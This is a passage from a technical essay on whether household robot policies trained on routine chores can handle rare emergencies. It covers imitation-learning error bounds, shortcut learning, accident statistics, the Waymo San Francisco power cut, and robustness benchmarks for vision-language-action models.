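Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation the demonstrators were in. The task has $T$ steps, and each wrong step costs 1. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be $\epsilon T$. But after a mistake, a plate may be wedged at an angle that no demonstrator ever had to deal with. The policy's good record tells us nothing about how it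 will do there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Adding up the cost of a first mistake at each step gives roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

The cost can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell's formal bound is slightly looser:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

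where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. For a five-minute chore with two decisions a second, $T$ is 600. If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, we would expect 0.06 wrong steps if mistakes had no later effects, but the bound allows 36. Doubling the length of the chore doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

This is a worst case, and robots do often recover, as the Figure robot did when it missed the last toy and tried again from another angle. They recover more reliably if their training includes recoveries. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed collecting these with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy attempts the task, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the engineers add these labels to the data and retrain the policy. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows only in proportion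 to $T$, provided an expert could recover from any single mistake with little extra cost.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A policy trained only on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The paper's method, DAgger, also trains on the expert's corrections in situations the policy reaches while driving. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. The experiment is small and old, but it is a clear example of a policy that did not learn to recover from mistakes when given more routine data.

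DAgger collects corrections only for situations the policy reaches. A dishwashing robot that wedges plates in every round of training will soon have plenty of corrections for wedged plates, but it will have few for pan fires because pans rarely catch fire. And some mistakes, such as dropping a tea towel on a lit hob, do damage even if an expert takes over immediately.

### Cues that fail in an emergency

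Routine data can also teach a policy to rely on features that happen to accompany the right answer in training, which researchers call shortcut learning. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A standard image-recognition network chose it 22% of the time, because texture had usually been enough to identify things in ordinary photographs. After training on pictures whose textures didn't indicate the answer, a network of the same design chose the shape 81% of the time.

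In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described how an imitator can mistake something that accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. They trained policies to play Atari games such as Pong from recordings of an expert, and in one version displayed the expert's previous move as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies trained with the number played worse, even though it removed no information from the picture. An expert's next move is usually the same as the last one, so a policy can predict the expert's moves well by repeating the number and relying less on the ball.

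A household robot makes two or three decisions a second, and nearly all of them continue what it was already doing. Even a policy with no record of its past movements can see the plate in the gripper and infer that the robot is loading dishes. The current task is an excellent guide to the next movement during a normal chore, but it would badly mislead the robot if a pan caught fire.

More recent work finds shortcuts in large robot policies too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace them partly to companies and laboratories pooling datasets that each have little variety and differ a lot from one another. If one laboratory records only cups on a white table and another only towels on a brown one, the colour of the table reveals the task, and a policy may learn to rely on that colour instead of the instruction.

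More varied data is a good remedy for this kind of shortcut. Sinha and colleagues note that the largest improvements under changed conditions often come from training bigger models on bigger and more diverse datasets. This finding supports the robot builders' view, but a robot will still learn to finish every chore unless its data include people who stop partway through.

### What a policy gains by learning when to stop

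Demonstrations seldom show somebody abandoning a chore, so a policy has little to gain from learning when to do so. Suppose that demonstrators abandon one chore in 10,000, always for a visible reason such as an overflowing sink. A policy that ignores the reasons can do no better than to give abandonment a probability of 0.0001 every time. Its average penalty for this choice is

$$-0.0001 \ln 0.0001 - 0.9999 \ln 0.9999 \approx 0.001$$

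A policy that recognised every reason people have for leaving a chore could bring the penalty down to almost zero, a reduction of at most 0.001 per chore. Learning to look for the dishwasher's racks reduced the penalty by 0.69 in the example with two kitchens.

Even this small incentive disappears if the interruptions are lost when the data is prepared. A filter for successful episodes, like π0.5's, would probably remove them, and labels can hide them. Suppose an operator stops loading plates to turn off a tap because the sink is overflowing, and an annotator labels that part separately as "turn off the tap". The policy learns to turn off a tap when someone asks, but not that an overflowing sink is a reason to do it unasked. If the annotator had kept it as a step within "load the dishwasher", the recording would still show the operator's decision to stop loading and turn off the tap.

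### Why a long accident-free record proves little

The robot's makers could reply that these worries don't matter if the robot has worked for thousands of hours without an accident. Suppose it has completed $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

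After 10,000 hours without an accident, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the robot has fewer than three accidents per 10,000 hours. That limit is 30 times the rate at which pans catch fire in our example. A robot that mishandles every pan fire would still have a 90% chance of working 10,000 hours without encountering one. Lowering the limit to one accident per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 accident-free hours, or about four months with 100 robots working day and night.

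In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Google's test fleet had then driven only about 1.3 million miles, and American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

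The inference also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company that updates its robot's policy every month, or starts selling the robot to families with toddlers, can't simply rely on its earlier test hours. Engineers can't easily replace the testing with a proof either. Sinha and colleagues say that safety guarantees are practically unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned parts.

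Staging emergencies is much more efficient than waiting for them. If the robot handles 300 staged pan fires without a failure, the same rule puts its failure rate per fire below 1%. At one fire per 100,000 hours, that is less than one mishandled fire in 10 million hours. Ordinary testing would need 30 million hours to show as much, or 34 years with 100 robots running continuously. The staged fires have to resemble real ones, and passing them doesn't show that the robot can handle a gas leak.

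### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Self-driving cars offer the best evidence of what happens when learned systems encounter rare events, because they have far more experience than household robots. By June 2026, the cars of Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 11 million hours, enough for an event that happens once in 100,000 hours to occur about 110 times. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. Although the analysis is Waymo's own, it relies mostly on public crash reports and seems to be good evidence that the cars drive safely in ordinary conditions.

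On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time so many requests came in that the answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

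Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable problems with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the day, some because of ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all these stops, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest.

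The consequences were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

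Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right. The cars could handle a single dark signal, which was a familiar event, but it was new for hundreds of cars to meet dark signals at the same time. Suppose ten people each answer three requests a minute. At 25 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait long. At 40 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 20 minutes. Testing cars one at a time would never reveal this backlog. The $3/n$ rule doesn't allow for it either, because it assumes that failures are independent.

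A household robot that stops and asks remote staff for help whenever it is unsure will usually be safe. But an earthquake would make thousands of robots unsure at once, just when many of their owners also needed help from those staff.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut. By Chollet's argument, though, the developers supplied this skill, so the fix doesn't show that the cars would cope better with a different kind of disaster. In their comments, San Francisco's agencies ask for broader preparation, with companies writing emergency plans and testing them in exercises with the city. The agencies argue that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen eventually.

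### Learning from failures

If routine data teach robots little about what to do when things go wrong, the obvious remedy is to train them on failures. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *Failing Forward*. They let a trained policy attempt tasks and saved the failed attempts. A motion planner then corrected some of the failures, producing new recordings of how to recover. So far this resembles DAgger, except that the corrections came from software instead of an expert.

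They also made use of the uncorrected failures. In place of π0.5's single action expert, the new system has two networks that refine random numbers into movements, one trained on successes and the other on failures. If $v_{\text{succ}}$ and $v_{\text{fail}}$ are the refinements that the two networks propose, the robot uses

$$v^* = v_{\text{succ}} - \hat{\lambda}\, v_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \hat{\lambda} = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \cos(v_{\text{succ}}, v_{\text{fail}})\bigr)$$

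where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. When the arm first reaches for a cup, successful and failed attempts look alike. The two proposals then point the same way, the cosine is close to 1, and the failure network has almost no influence. Once the proposals diverge, for instance because the grip is slipping, $\hat{\lambda}$ grows and pushes the arm away from what failed before.

The researchers tested this in simulation on three tasks with objects or clutter that were absent from training. They ran each method 75 times per task.

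| Task | Successes only | Corrected failures added | Steering away from failures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand an unseen cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes on a cluttered table | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Put unseen fruit into a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Most of each of these large improvements came from the corrected failures. Some of that may be due to having more data, since the corrected recordings were added to the successful ones. Steering added another 7 to 9 points. With 75 attempts per task, a gain of that size could be chance in any one task, but it is more convincing because it appears in all three. On a standard benchmark where π0.5 already succeeded 96.9% of the time, the full method reached 98.4%.

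Steering made a bigger difference on a real robot arm. The same trained model picked up a yellow cube in 50% of 50 trials without steering and 92% with it. This was a single task, and the model had trained on it.

Training on failures therefore helps with new objects and unfamiliar clutter, and probably with accidents that start with the robot's own handling errors. It may, for example, stop a robot from dropping a tea towel on the hob. But success in these tasks still meant completing them. The failure network learned which movements lose hold of a cube, but that would not steer a robot away from loading plates beside a fire.

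### Generating emergencies and filming people

Simulation can produce emergencies in any quantity. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can present its driving software with a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The Decoder explains that most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings, so they can't go far beyond what its cars have encountered. Genie 3 was trained on a huge, varied collection of videos, and Waymo then adapted it to produce both camera and laser sensor data.

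A similar simulator for kitchens would supply the missing emergencies and give them enough weight in training. Ten thousand generated fires of 30 seconds each come to only 83 hours, but they would make up about 0.8% of the segments if added to 10,000 hours of chores. But the simulated fire would have to respond correctly to what the robot does, so that water makes burning oil erupt and a lid puts it out. A video can look realistic and still get this wrong. Developers would also have to decide which emergencies to generate and what the robot should do in each. Simulation can cover events that change the goal, which training on clumsy failures can't, but mainly those that a developer has thought of.

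The measured effect of training on generated fires is also less clear than that of training on failure data. To measure it properly, a company would have to train one policy with generated fires and one without, then compare them on real fires, preferably small ones in a laboratory.

Video of people is the most promising source of unplanned emergencies. Figure's dataset reportedly grows by 50,000 hours a day. If people meet a certain kind of emergency once in 100,000 hours, a dataset growing at that rate would gain an example every two days, provided people kept filming and the company kept the clip. The recordings would show what people did, including when they abandoned the chore, but not how much force they used, for example when pressing on a lid.

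Emergencies would remain a tiny share of the data, so engineers would still have to find them and give them extra weight. Figure has measured a benefit for familiar chores in new homes. This shows that robots can learn from video of people, but it leaves open whether they can learn when to stop that way.

### A test of whether routine data are enough

The overflowing-sink test compared policies trained in a few homes with policies trained in many. A stronger test would also vary the amount of routine experience. Engineers could remove every emergency from the recordings, then train three policies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of chores. A fourth policy could train on 10,000 hours of chores plus 200 short recordings of people stopping a chore partway through for various reasons.

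Each policy would then face about 60 staged events of kinds absent from the recordings, while still under instruction to load the dishwasher. The engineers would first check that each policy could carry out the right response when told to. They would also stage an equal number of harmless surprises, such as birthday candles or a ringing phone, because otherwise a robot that abandons its task whenever something unusual happens would get a perfect score.

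Sixty events per policy would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of sensible responses from 10% to 30% as routine hours increased. Such a rise would be good evidence that routine data can teach a robot about emergencies, provided the robot didn't also react more to candles and phones. If the share stayed flat through a hundredfold increase in routine hours, while the policy with 200 interruptions did much better, recording interruptions would help the makers more than adding chores.

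A good response to a fire would be harder to interpret if the robot's policy were built on a vision-language model. Removing fires from the robot recordings doesn't remove them from the web text and pictures the model learned from earlier, so the response might come from that earlier training. To attribute it to the routine data, engineers would need to see the same response from a policy that started from random values, as Helix 2.5 did, and had never trained on a video of a fire.

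## Whether robots have learned the task or only the familiar scene

Engineers need to know what a robot learned from ordinary chores to interpret what it does in a fire. It may have learned to load a dishwasher, or only to make certain movements in a kitchen that looks a certain way, and on a normal day nobody could tell which. Trials in unseen homes make pure memorisation unlikely for the best robots. But a new home changes the layout, the objects and the light at once, so engineers can't tell from a failure there which change caused it.

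### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation test starts with a task that the policy performs well. Engineers change one feature, run the task many more times and compare the success rates. If success falls from 90% to 45%, the loss is 45 percentage points, or half the original rate.

Each change tests in a different way whether a policy has learned the task or only the scene. Suppose the task is to put a bowl on a plate.

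| Change | Policy that has learned the task | Policy that has learned the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Move the bowl | Reaches for the bowl | Reaches for the place where the bowl used to be |
| Move the camera | Still finds the bowl | Misses, because the bowl appears elsewhere in the image |
| Change the lighting | Carries on | Carries on, unless it relied on the old lighting |
| Reword the instruction | Carries on | Carries on |
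| Ask for the bowl on the stove | Puts it on the stove | Puts it on the plate |
| Take the bowl away | Stops or looks for it | Closes its gripper on nothing |

Rewording the instruction is a poor test by itself, because a policy that ignores language will pass it. The test becomes informative when the engineers also change the goal.

### Moving the salad dressing

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles bowls, bottles and groceries. Recent models usually succeed more than 90% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects have shifted by amounts too small to notice. A policy could get nearly full marks by repeating what it did in training.

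They therefore built a version with larger changes and ran each task 50 times. They tested π0.5, its predecessor π0, and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, later ran their own model on the same benchmark and set out the average success rates side by side:

| Model | New look or size of object | New position | New wording | New task | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
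| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0% | 9.5% | 85.7% | 20.4% | 45.1% |

π0.5 succeeded 95.8% of the time when the instruction was reworded, but almost never when the task itself changed. This is the pattern to expect from a policy that makes little use of the instruction, so the high score with new wording may not show that π0.5 understands paraphrases.

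Moving the objects was nearly as damaging. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 at about 0.4 units. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects moved, while the other two models scored zero. So π0.5 had some ability to find moved objects, which the standard test could not reveal because all three models did well on it.

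Zhou and colleagues also describe a task in which they instructed the arm to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm reached for the usual place and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the dressing.

Combining skills was also difficult. One model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction included both tasks.

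### Cameras, starting poses and blank instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose lowered scores the most. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera moved, and to 6.6% with a new starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% respectively. New background textures lowered its score by less than five points.

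The drop in performance from a new starting pose helps show what a policy has learned, because the objects and the goal stay the same. A policy that can locate a bowl and steer towards it should be able to do so from most positions, but one that has only learned a path may fail if it starts somewhere else.

Fei and colleagues also found that extra objects on the table hardly affected five of the models, whereas moving the target object made them perform much worse. A policy that moves to a remembered position would cope with clutter as long as nothing blocked its path, so coping with clutter doesn't show that a policy can identify the target object.

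Rewording the instruction caused an average loss of 25 points, the second smallest of the seven. To find out why the loss was so small, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success barely changed on tasks that involve picking out an object, and fell substantially only on the long tasks. They then asked models to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the models tended to reach for the soup.

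These policies did use their cameras, though, rather than blindly replaying recordings. With every camera image blacked out, success fell to almost zero. With only the room camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time using the camera on the robot's wrist. They used what they saw to guide their movements, but much less to decide what to do. This could matter in a kitchen, because a wrist camera pointed at a plate may show most of what a robot needs to load it but nothing of the hob.

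### When a loss is a good sign

A robot should do the same thing when someone rephrases a request, but not when someone asks for something different. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Colosseum V2*, using 28 simulated tasks, 19 kinds of change and 200 attempts for each combination. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much simpler policy that had no earlier training on web data. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

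ACT lost almost nothing whatever happened to the instruction. In the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost more of its original success the further the words were from those in training:

| Instruction | Share of success that π0.5 lost |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| Instruction from a different task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

ACT looks like the more robust policy on a chart of average losses, but Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores language. It could still succeed without language if the objects on the table were enough to reveal the task.

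π0.5's losses are a mixture of good and bad signs. A robot that has been told to do something else ought to stop doing the original task, so the 87.8% loss may partly reflect attention to the words. The 63.6% loss is a plain failure, since a paraphrase asks for the same thing. π0.5 seems to have depended on the instruction without having a firm grasp of its meaning.

These percentages are based on few successes, because π0.5 completed only 12.6% of its attempts at the two-armed tasks before anything changed, compared with 44.5% for ACT. But the LIBERO-PRO results show a similar trade-off. Leap-VLA was much better than the other three models at new tasks, but its performance fell the most when the instructions were reworded. A benchmark that rewards only steady performance under rewording would favour the models that use the instructions least.

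### Several changes at once

Real kitchens rarely change in one respect at a time. Let $s_{00}$ be a policy's success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates with each of two changes alone, and $s_{11}$ its rate with both. The measure that Fei and colleagues use is zero when

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

If two changes to a robot's test conditions act independently, the second removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the first is present. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time with either change alone should then succeed 40% of the time with both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this calculation predicts when tested on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each condition.

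*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model coped with each change alone but failed when the changes were combined. Xiao and colleagues tested 12 models under combinations of changes and scored how much of its normal performance each model kept, with 100 meaning all of it. The average score was 16.5 when the changes all belonged to one category, such as visual changes, and 2.9 when they came from three categories. The team deliberately selected damaging combinations, so these scores describe hard cases rather than typical conditions.

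A fire might well be a hard case because it adds flickering orange light, smoke that hides part of the view and perhaps a person running past. A policy that works under each of these conditions alone may fail when they occur together.

### Why the robot would probably go on loading

A robot beside a burning pan could fail by fumbling its response, freezing or continuing to handle the plates. Continuing is the most likely failure at first, as shown most clearly by how policies behave when someone changes their task.

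Yang and colleagues examined recordings of Leap-VLA's failures. When told to turn off the stove, the robot turned the burner on in both recorded failures, an error that could make things worse during a fire. When told to put a wine bottle on the stove, it took the bottle to the rack, as it had in training, in two of six failures. On the original tasks it failed in other ways, such as letting the bottle slip. These counts are very small, but they are consistent with the behaviour of the models that went for the soup when asked for tomato sauce.

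In those tests, the policy often returned to the old task despite an explicit instruction to do something else. In the pan fire, the instruction and the plate in the gripper are both cues to continue the old task, and the flames are the only cue to stop.

Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence would have to be. Let $x$ be everything the robot senses. For a policy that perfectly matches its demonstrators, the odds of leaving the chore are

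$$\frac{P(\text{leave} \mid x)}{P(\text{load} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{leave})}{P(x \mid \text{load})} \times \frac{P(\text{leave})}{P(\text{load})}$$

The last fraction compares how often demonstrators left the chore with how often they carried on, which was about 1 to 10,000 in the earlier example of abandoned chores. The policy will therefore favour leaving only if what it senses is more than 10,000 times as typical of moments when people left as of moments when they carried on. Flames would easily exceed that threshold if the recordings showed people leaving because of fires. Without such recordings, the first fraction could stay close to 1 unless web training makes up for their absence, and the policy would still favour loading by about 10,000 to 1.

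A robot is less likely to fumble its task while a fire is small than once smoke has spread across its cameras. The better models in LIBERO-Plus performed almost as well with new backgrounds, different lighting or extra objects, and a small flame on the far side of the room may affect them just as little. Engineers want a policy to ignore irrelevant changes, but one that has never learned why a fire matters may ignore the fire too.

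### Teaching a policy to do nothing

A policy trained only on successful demonstrations is unlikely to freeze, because its training data contains no examples of freezing. When Yang and colleagues gave their model instructions that mentioned objects missing from the scene, it still acted on essentially every attempt, sometimes grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle.

One attempted remedy paired existing recordings with instructions that mentioned missing objects, and labelled the correct action as no movement. This produced 240 training episodes without any new work on a robot. After fine-tuning, the simulated scene was in motion in about 41% of video frames when the instruction didn't fit, and the model still completed all 20 attempts at possible tasks.

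Next they trained the model to write a short description of the scene and judge whether the instruction matched it. The first version of this judge blocked every task, including the possible ones. All its examples of bad instructions had come from one set of scenes, so it had learned to reject those scenes. When the researchers added good instructions for the same scenes and gave the written judgements less weight in training, the judge blocked 166 of 180 mismatched attempts and allowed all 20 possible ones. Even without the judge, the policy now stayed still on every mismatched attempt.

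This result gives some evidence that a few hundred well-chosen examples can teach a robot when to stop. It also shows how easily even a system meant to check for mistakes can come to rely on the scene as a shortcut. But the system wouldn't help with the fire, because the dishwasher and the plates are present and an instruction to load the plates therefore matches the scene.

### How far this applies to household robots

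Differences between simulated and real images can't explain the collapses on LIBERO, because the same models had scored over 90% in the same simulator before anything changed. But they could still mean that real robots react differently to such changes. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *REALM* by running nearly 800 pairs of trials, one real and one simulated, with three models, seven tasks and five kinds of change. The models' progress in simulation correlated strongly with their progress on the real robot (p < 0.001 under every kind of change).

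Colosseum V2's own check, which covered one ACT policy and five tasks, was less reassuring. Simulated results accounted for about half of the variation in real success rates ($R^2 = 0.49$). They were better at predicting how much of its success a policy would keep after a change, with an average error of 12.3 points. Overall, simulation seems reasonably good for identifying which changes hurt a policy but poor for predicting how often a robot will succeed in a real kitchen.

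A better objection is that many of the tested models learned these tasks from small, uniform datasets, which encourage shortcuts. The REALM results support this objection. REALM's models were fine-tuned on DROID, a large dataset of real robot recordings with unusually varied camera angles, and moving an object lowered π0's progress score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On LIBERO-PRO, moving objects reduced π0's success rate to zero. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because REALM gives credit for partly finished tasks and the objects may have moved by different amounts. Still, one would expect this kind of difference if uniform data caused most of the collapse on LIBERO-PRO.

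Varied data did not remove the problem. Of REALM's 15 kinds of change, replacing the object with an unseen one had the largest effect, and moving the object had the second-largest. The two π models performed much better with a new skill on a familiar object. This suggests that a household robot may have more trouble with an unfamiliar colander than with a request to lift a familiar pan instead of pushing it.

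Targeted training also helps. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied recordings, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenarios that all 12 of their models had failed, and it gained 72.4 points on similar held-out scenarios. There were only six of these, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Both improvements came from extra training, and François Chollet argues that more training data can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise.

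The makers' best evidence is that the most broadly trained models do better. In VLA-GAUGE, π0.5 succeeded on 64.1% of attempts at unseen examples of the kinds of task used in training, while the 12 models averaged 32.9%. On tasks outside the training distribution, π0.5 scored 45.5%, the next best model scored 14.8%, and the average was 7.2%. By contrast, a model with a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO averaged 8.0% across VLA-GAUGE. π0.7 also put rubbish in the dish tub when asked, contrary to the usual pattern in its training data, so a model can learn not to revert to the usual task.

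Puzzlingly, π0.5 did very well on VLA-GAUGE's unfamiliar tasks, though it had scored only 0.8% on LIBERO-PRO's new ones. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that LIBERO-PRO can change the goal while leaving the training scene much as it was. The familiar scene may trigger a routine learned in training, which an unfamiliar scene would not do. If so, a robot could cope with unfamiliar kitchens and still perform worst when something unusual happens in its most familiar one.

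Broad training did not protect π0.5 from this in LIBERO-PRO, and Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged the general abilities of the models they tested. This matters in practice because some companies plan to let owners teach a robot by demonstrating chores at home, and recordings of one family loading one dishwasher vary very little.

### What would show that a robot has learned to load a dishwasher

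Suppose a robot loads the dishwasher successfully in 90% of attempts in a kitchen where it trained. To show that it has learned the task, it should pass three kinds of test that its developers didn't use in training.

1. **Changes that leave the task the same.** Engineers move the plates, start the arm in a different pose, shift a camera and rephrase the request, first separately and then together. Success should stay close to 90%.
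2. **New goals in the same kitchen.** The robot hears "load only the cups" or "put the plates on the table", after the engineers have checked that it can make the necessary movements. It should succeed about as often as it does at the original task.
3. **Requests that make no sense.** The sink is empty, or the instruction is a string of random letters. The robot should stop or ask what to do.

With 200 attempts per condition, the engineers could be fairly confident that a fall from 90% to 80% was real, since chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven points. The new goals are the most informative part of the test, because a policy that relied only on the scene would score close to zero on them. Even a 50% success rate would be good evidence that the robot used the instruction to choose what to do.

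π0.5's results on LIBERO-PRO fall far short of this standard.

If a robot passed all three parts and then went on loading plates beside a burning pan, a memorised path could not explain its behaviour. The robot might, for example, have failed to recognise the fire, or recognised it but failed to use that information when choosing its next movement.

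## Whether knowledge of hazards leads to the right action

Robot makers can reasonably argue that emergencies are not too rare to learn from. Fires, falls and choking are rare in recordings of chores, but the web has plenty of text and video about them. A vision-language model trained on that material can generate advice to cover burning oil and never douse it with water. The makers may then only need to get the robot to act on this knowledge, rather than stage thousands of fires.

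To use it, the robot at the dishwasher has to get through five stages, and it can fail at any of them.

| Stage | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Seeing the flames | No camera faces the hob |
| Judging them dangerous | The robot takes them for an ordinary gas flame |
| Dropping the current instruction | It registers a fire and plans the next plate anyway |
| Choosing a response | It decides to fetch water |
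| Carrying the response out | It puts the lid in the dishwasher instead of on the pan |

If the robot gets each of the five stages right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones went well, it deals with the fire successfully $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. A single weak stage also limits the overall success rate. A robot that sets aside its assigned task in only one fire out of ten can't deal with more than 10% of fires, however skilled it is at handling objects.

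### Seeing the flames

A robot may have to search for an emergency before it can see one. In HomeSafeBench, one of several tests of whether models can spot household hazards, the model explores a home to find them. In *HomeEmergency* (Mullen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a project published by Amazon, a robot hears a noise somewhere in a simulated home and has to find the source and decide whether it is an emergency. The robot keeps a map that links each person to the rooms where they might be, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. For example, the robot might estimate a 30% chance that the owner is in the kitchen, then hear a thud that is six times as likely if she is there as if she is elsewhere. The odds rise from 3:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72%, so the robot checks the kitchen first.

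A vision-language model judges whether what the robot finds is an emergency. The team also demonstrated the method on a consumer robot, but the project's summary gives no success rates. Sound would help a robot facing away from the hob, since it could hear a smoke alarm without seeing it.

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models in 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools. After an evacuation alarm, the model has to explore the building to check that nobody is left inside, then choose the safest room for people to gather in. When a program kept the map for them, the eight open-weight models entered 52% of the rooms on average and saw 39% of the objects. Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered 98% and saw 80%.

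Dense smoke, with visibility of 2.5 metres, reduced the share of objects seen by 25 percentage points for the open models and 39 points for the three closed ones. In darkness, the models still saw most of what they had seen before, but they recorded much less of it correctly. The smoke in these trials was there from the start and did not spread, so the trials provide little evidence about a small pan fire in the first half minute, when the view is still clear. They are more relevant to a fire in another room.

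### Judging them dangerous

Seeing flames isn't enough for a robot to know what to do, because a lit gas ring has them too. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks began as tests of this kind of judgement. The first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports and contains 500,000 situations. The paper reports a top "alignment rate" of 84.3%. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of the common sense that a later version, ASIMOV-2.0, is meant to test. One is that a box may be too heavy to lift, and the other is that nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a model tested on ASIMOV-2.0 must judge which injury is most likely in a scenario, how severe it would be, and whether a given action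 would reduce or increase the risk.

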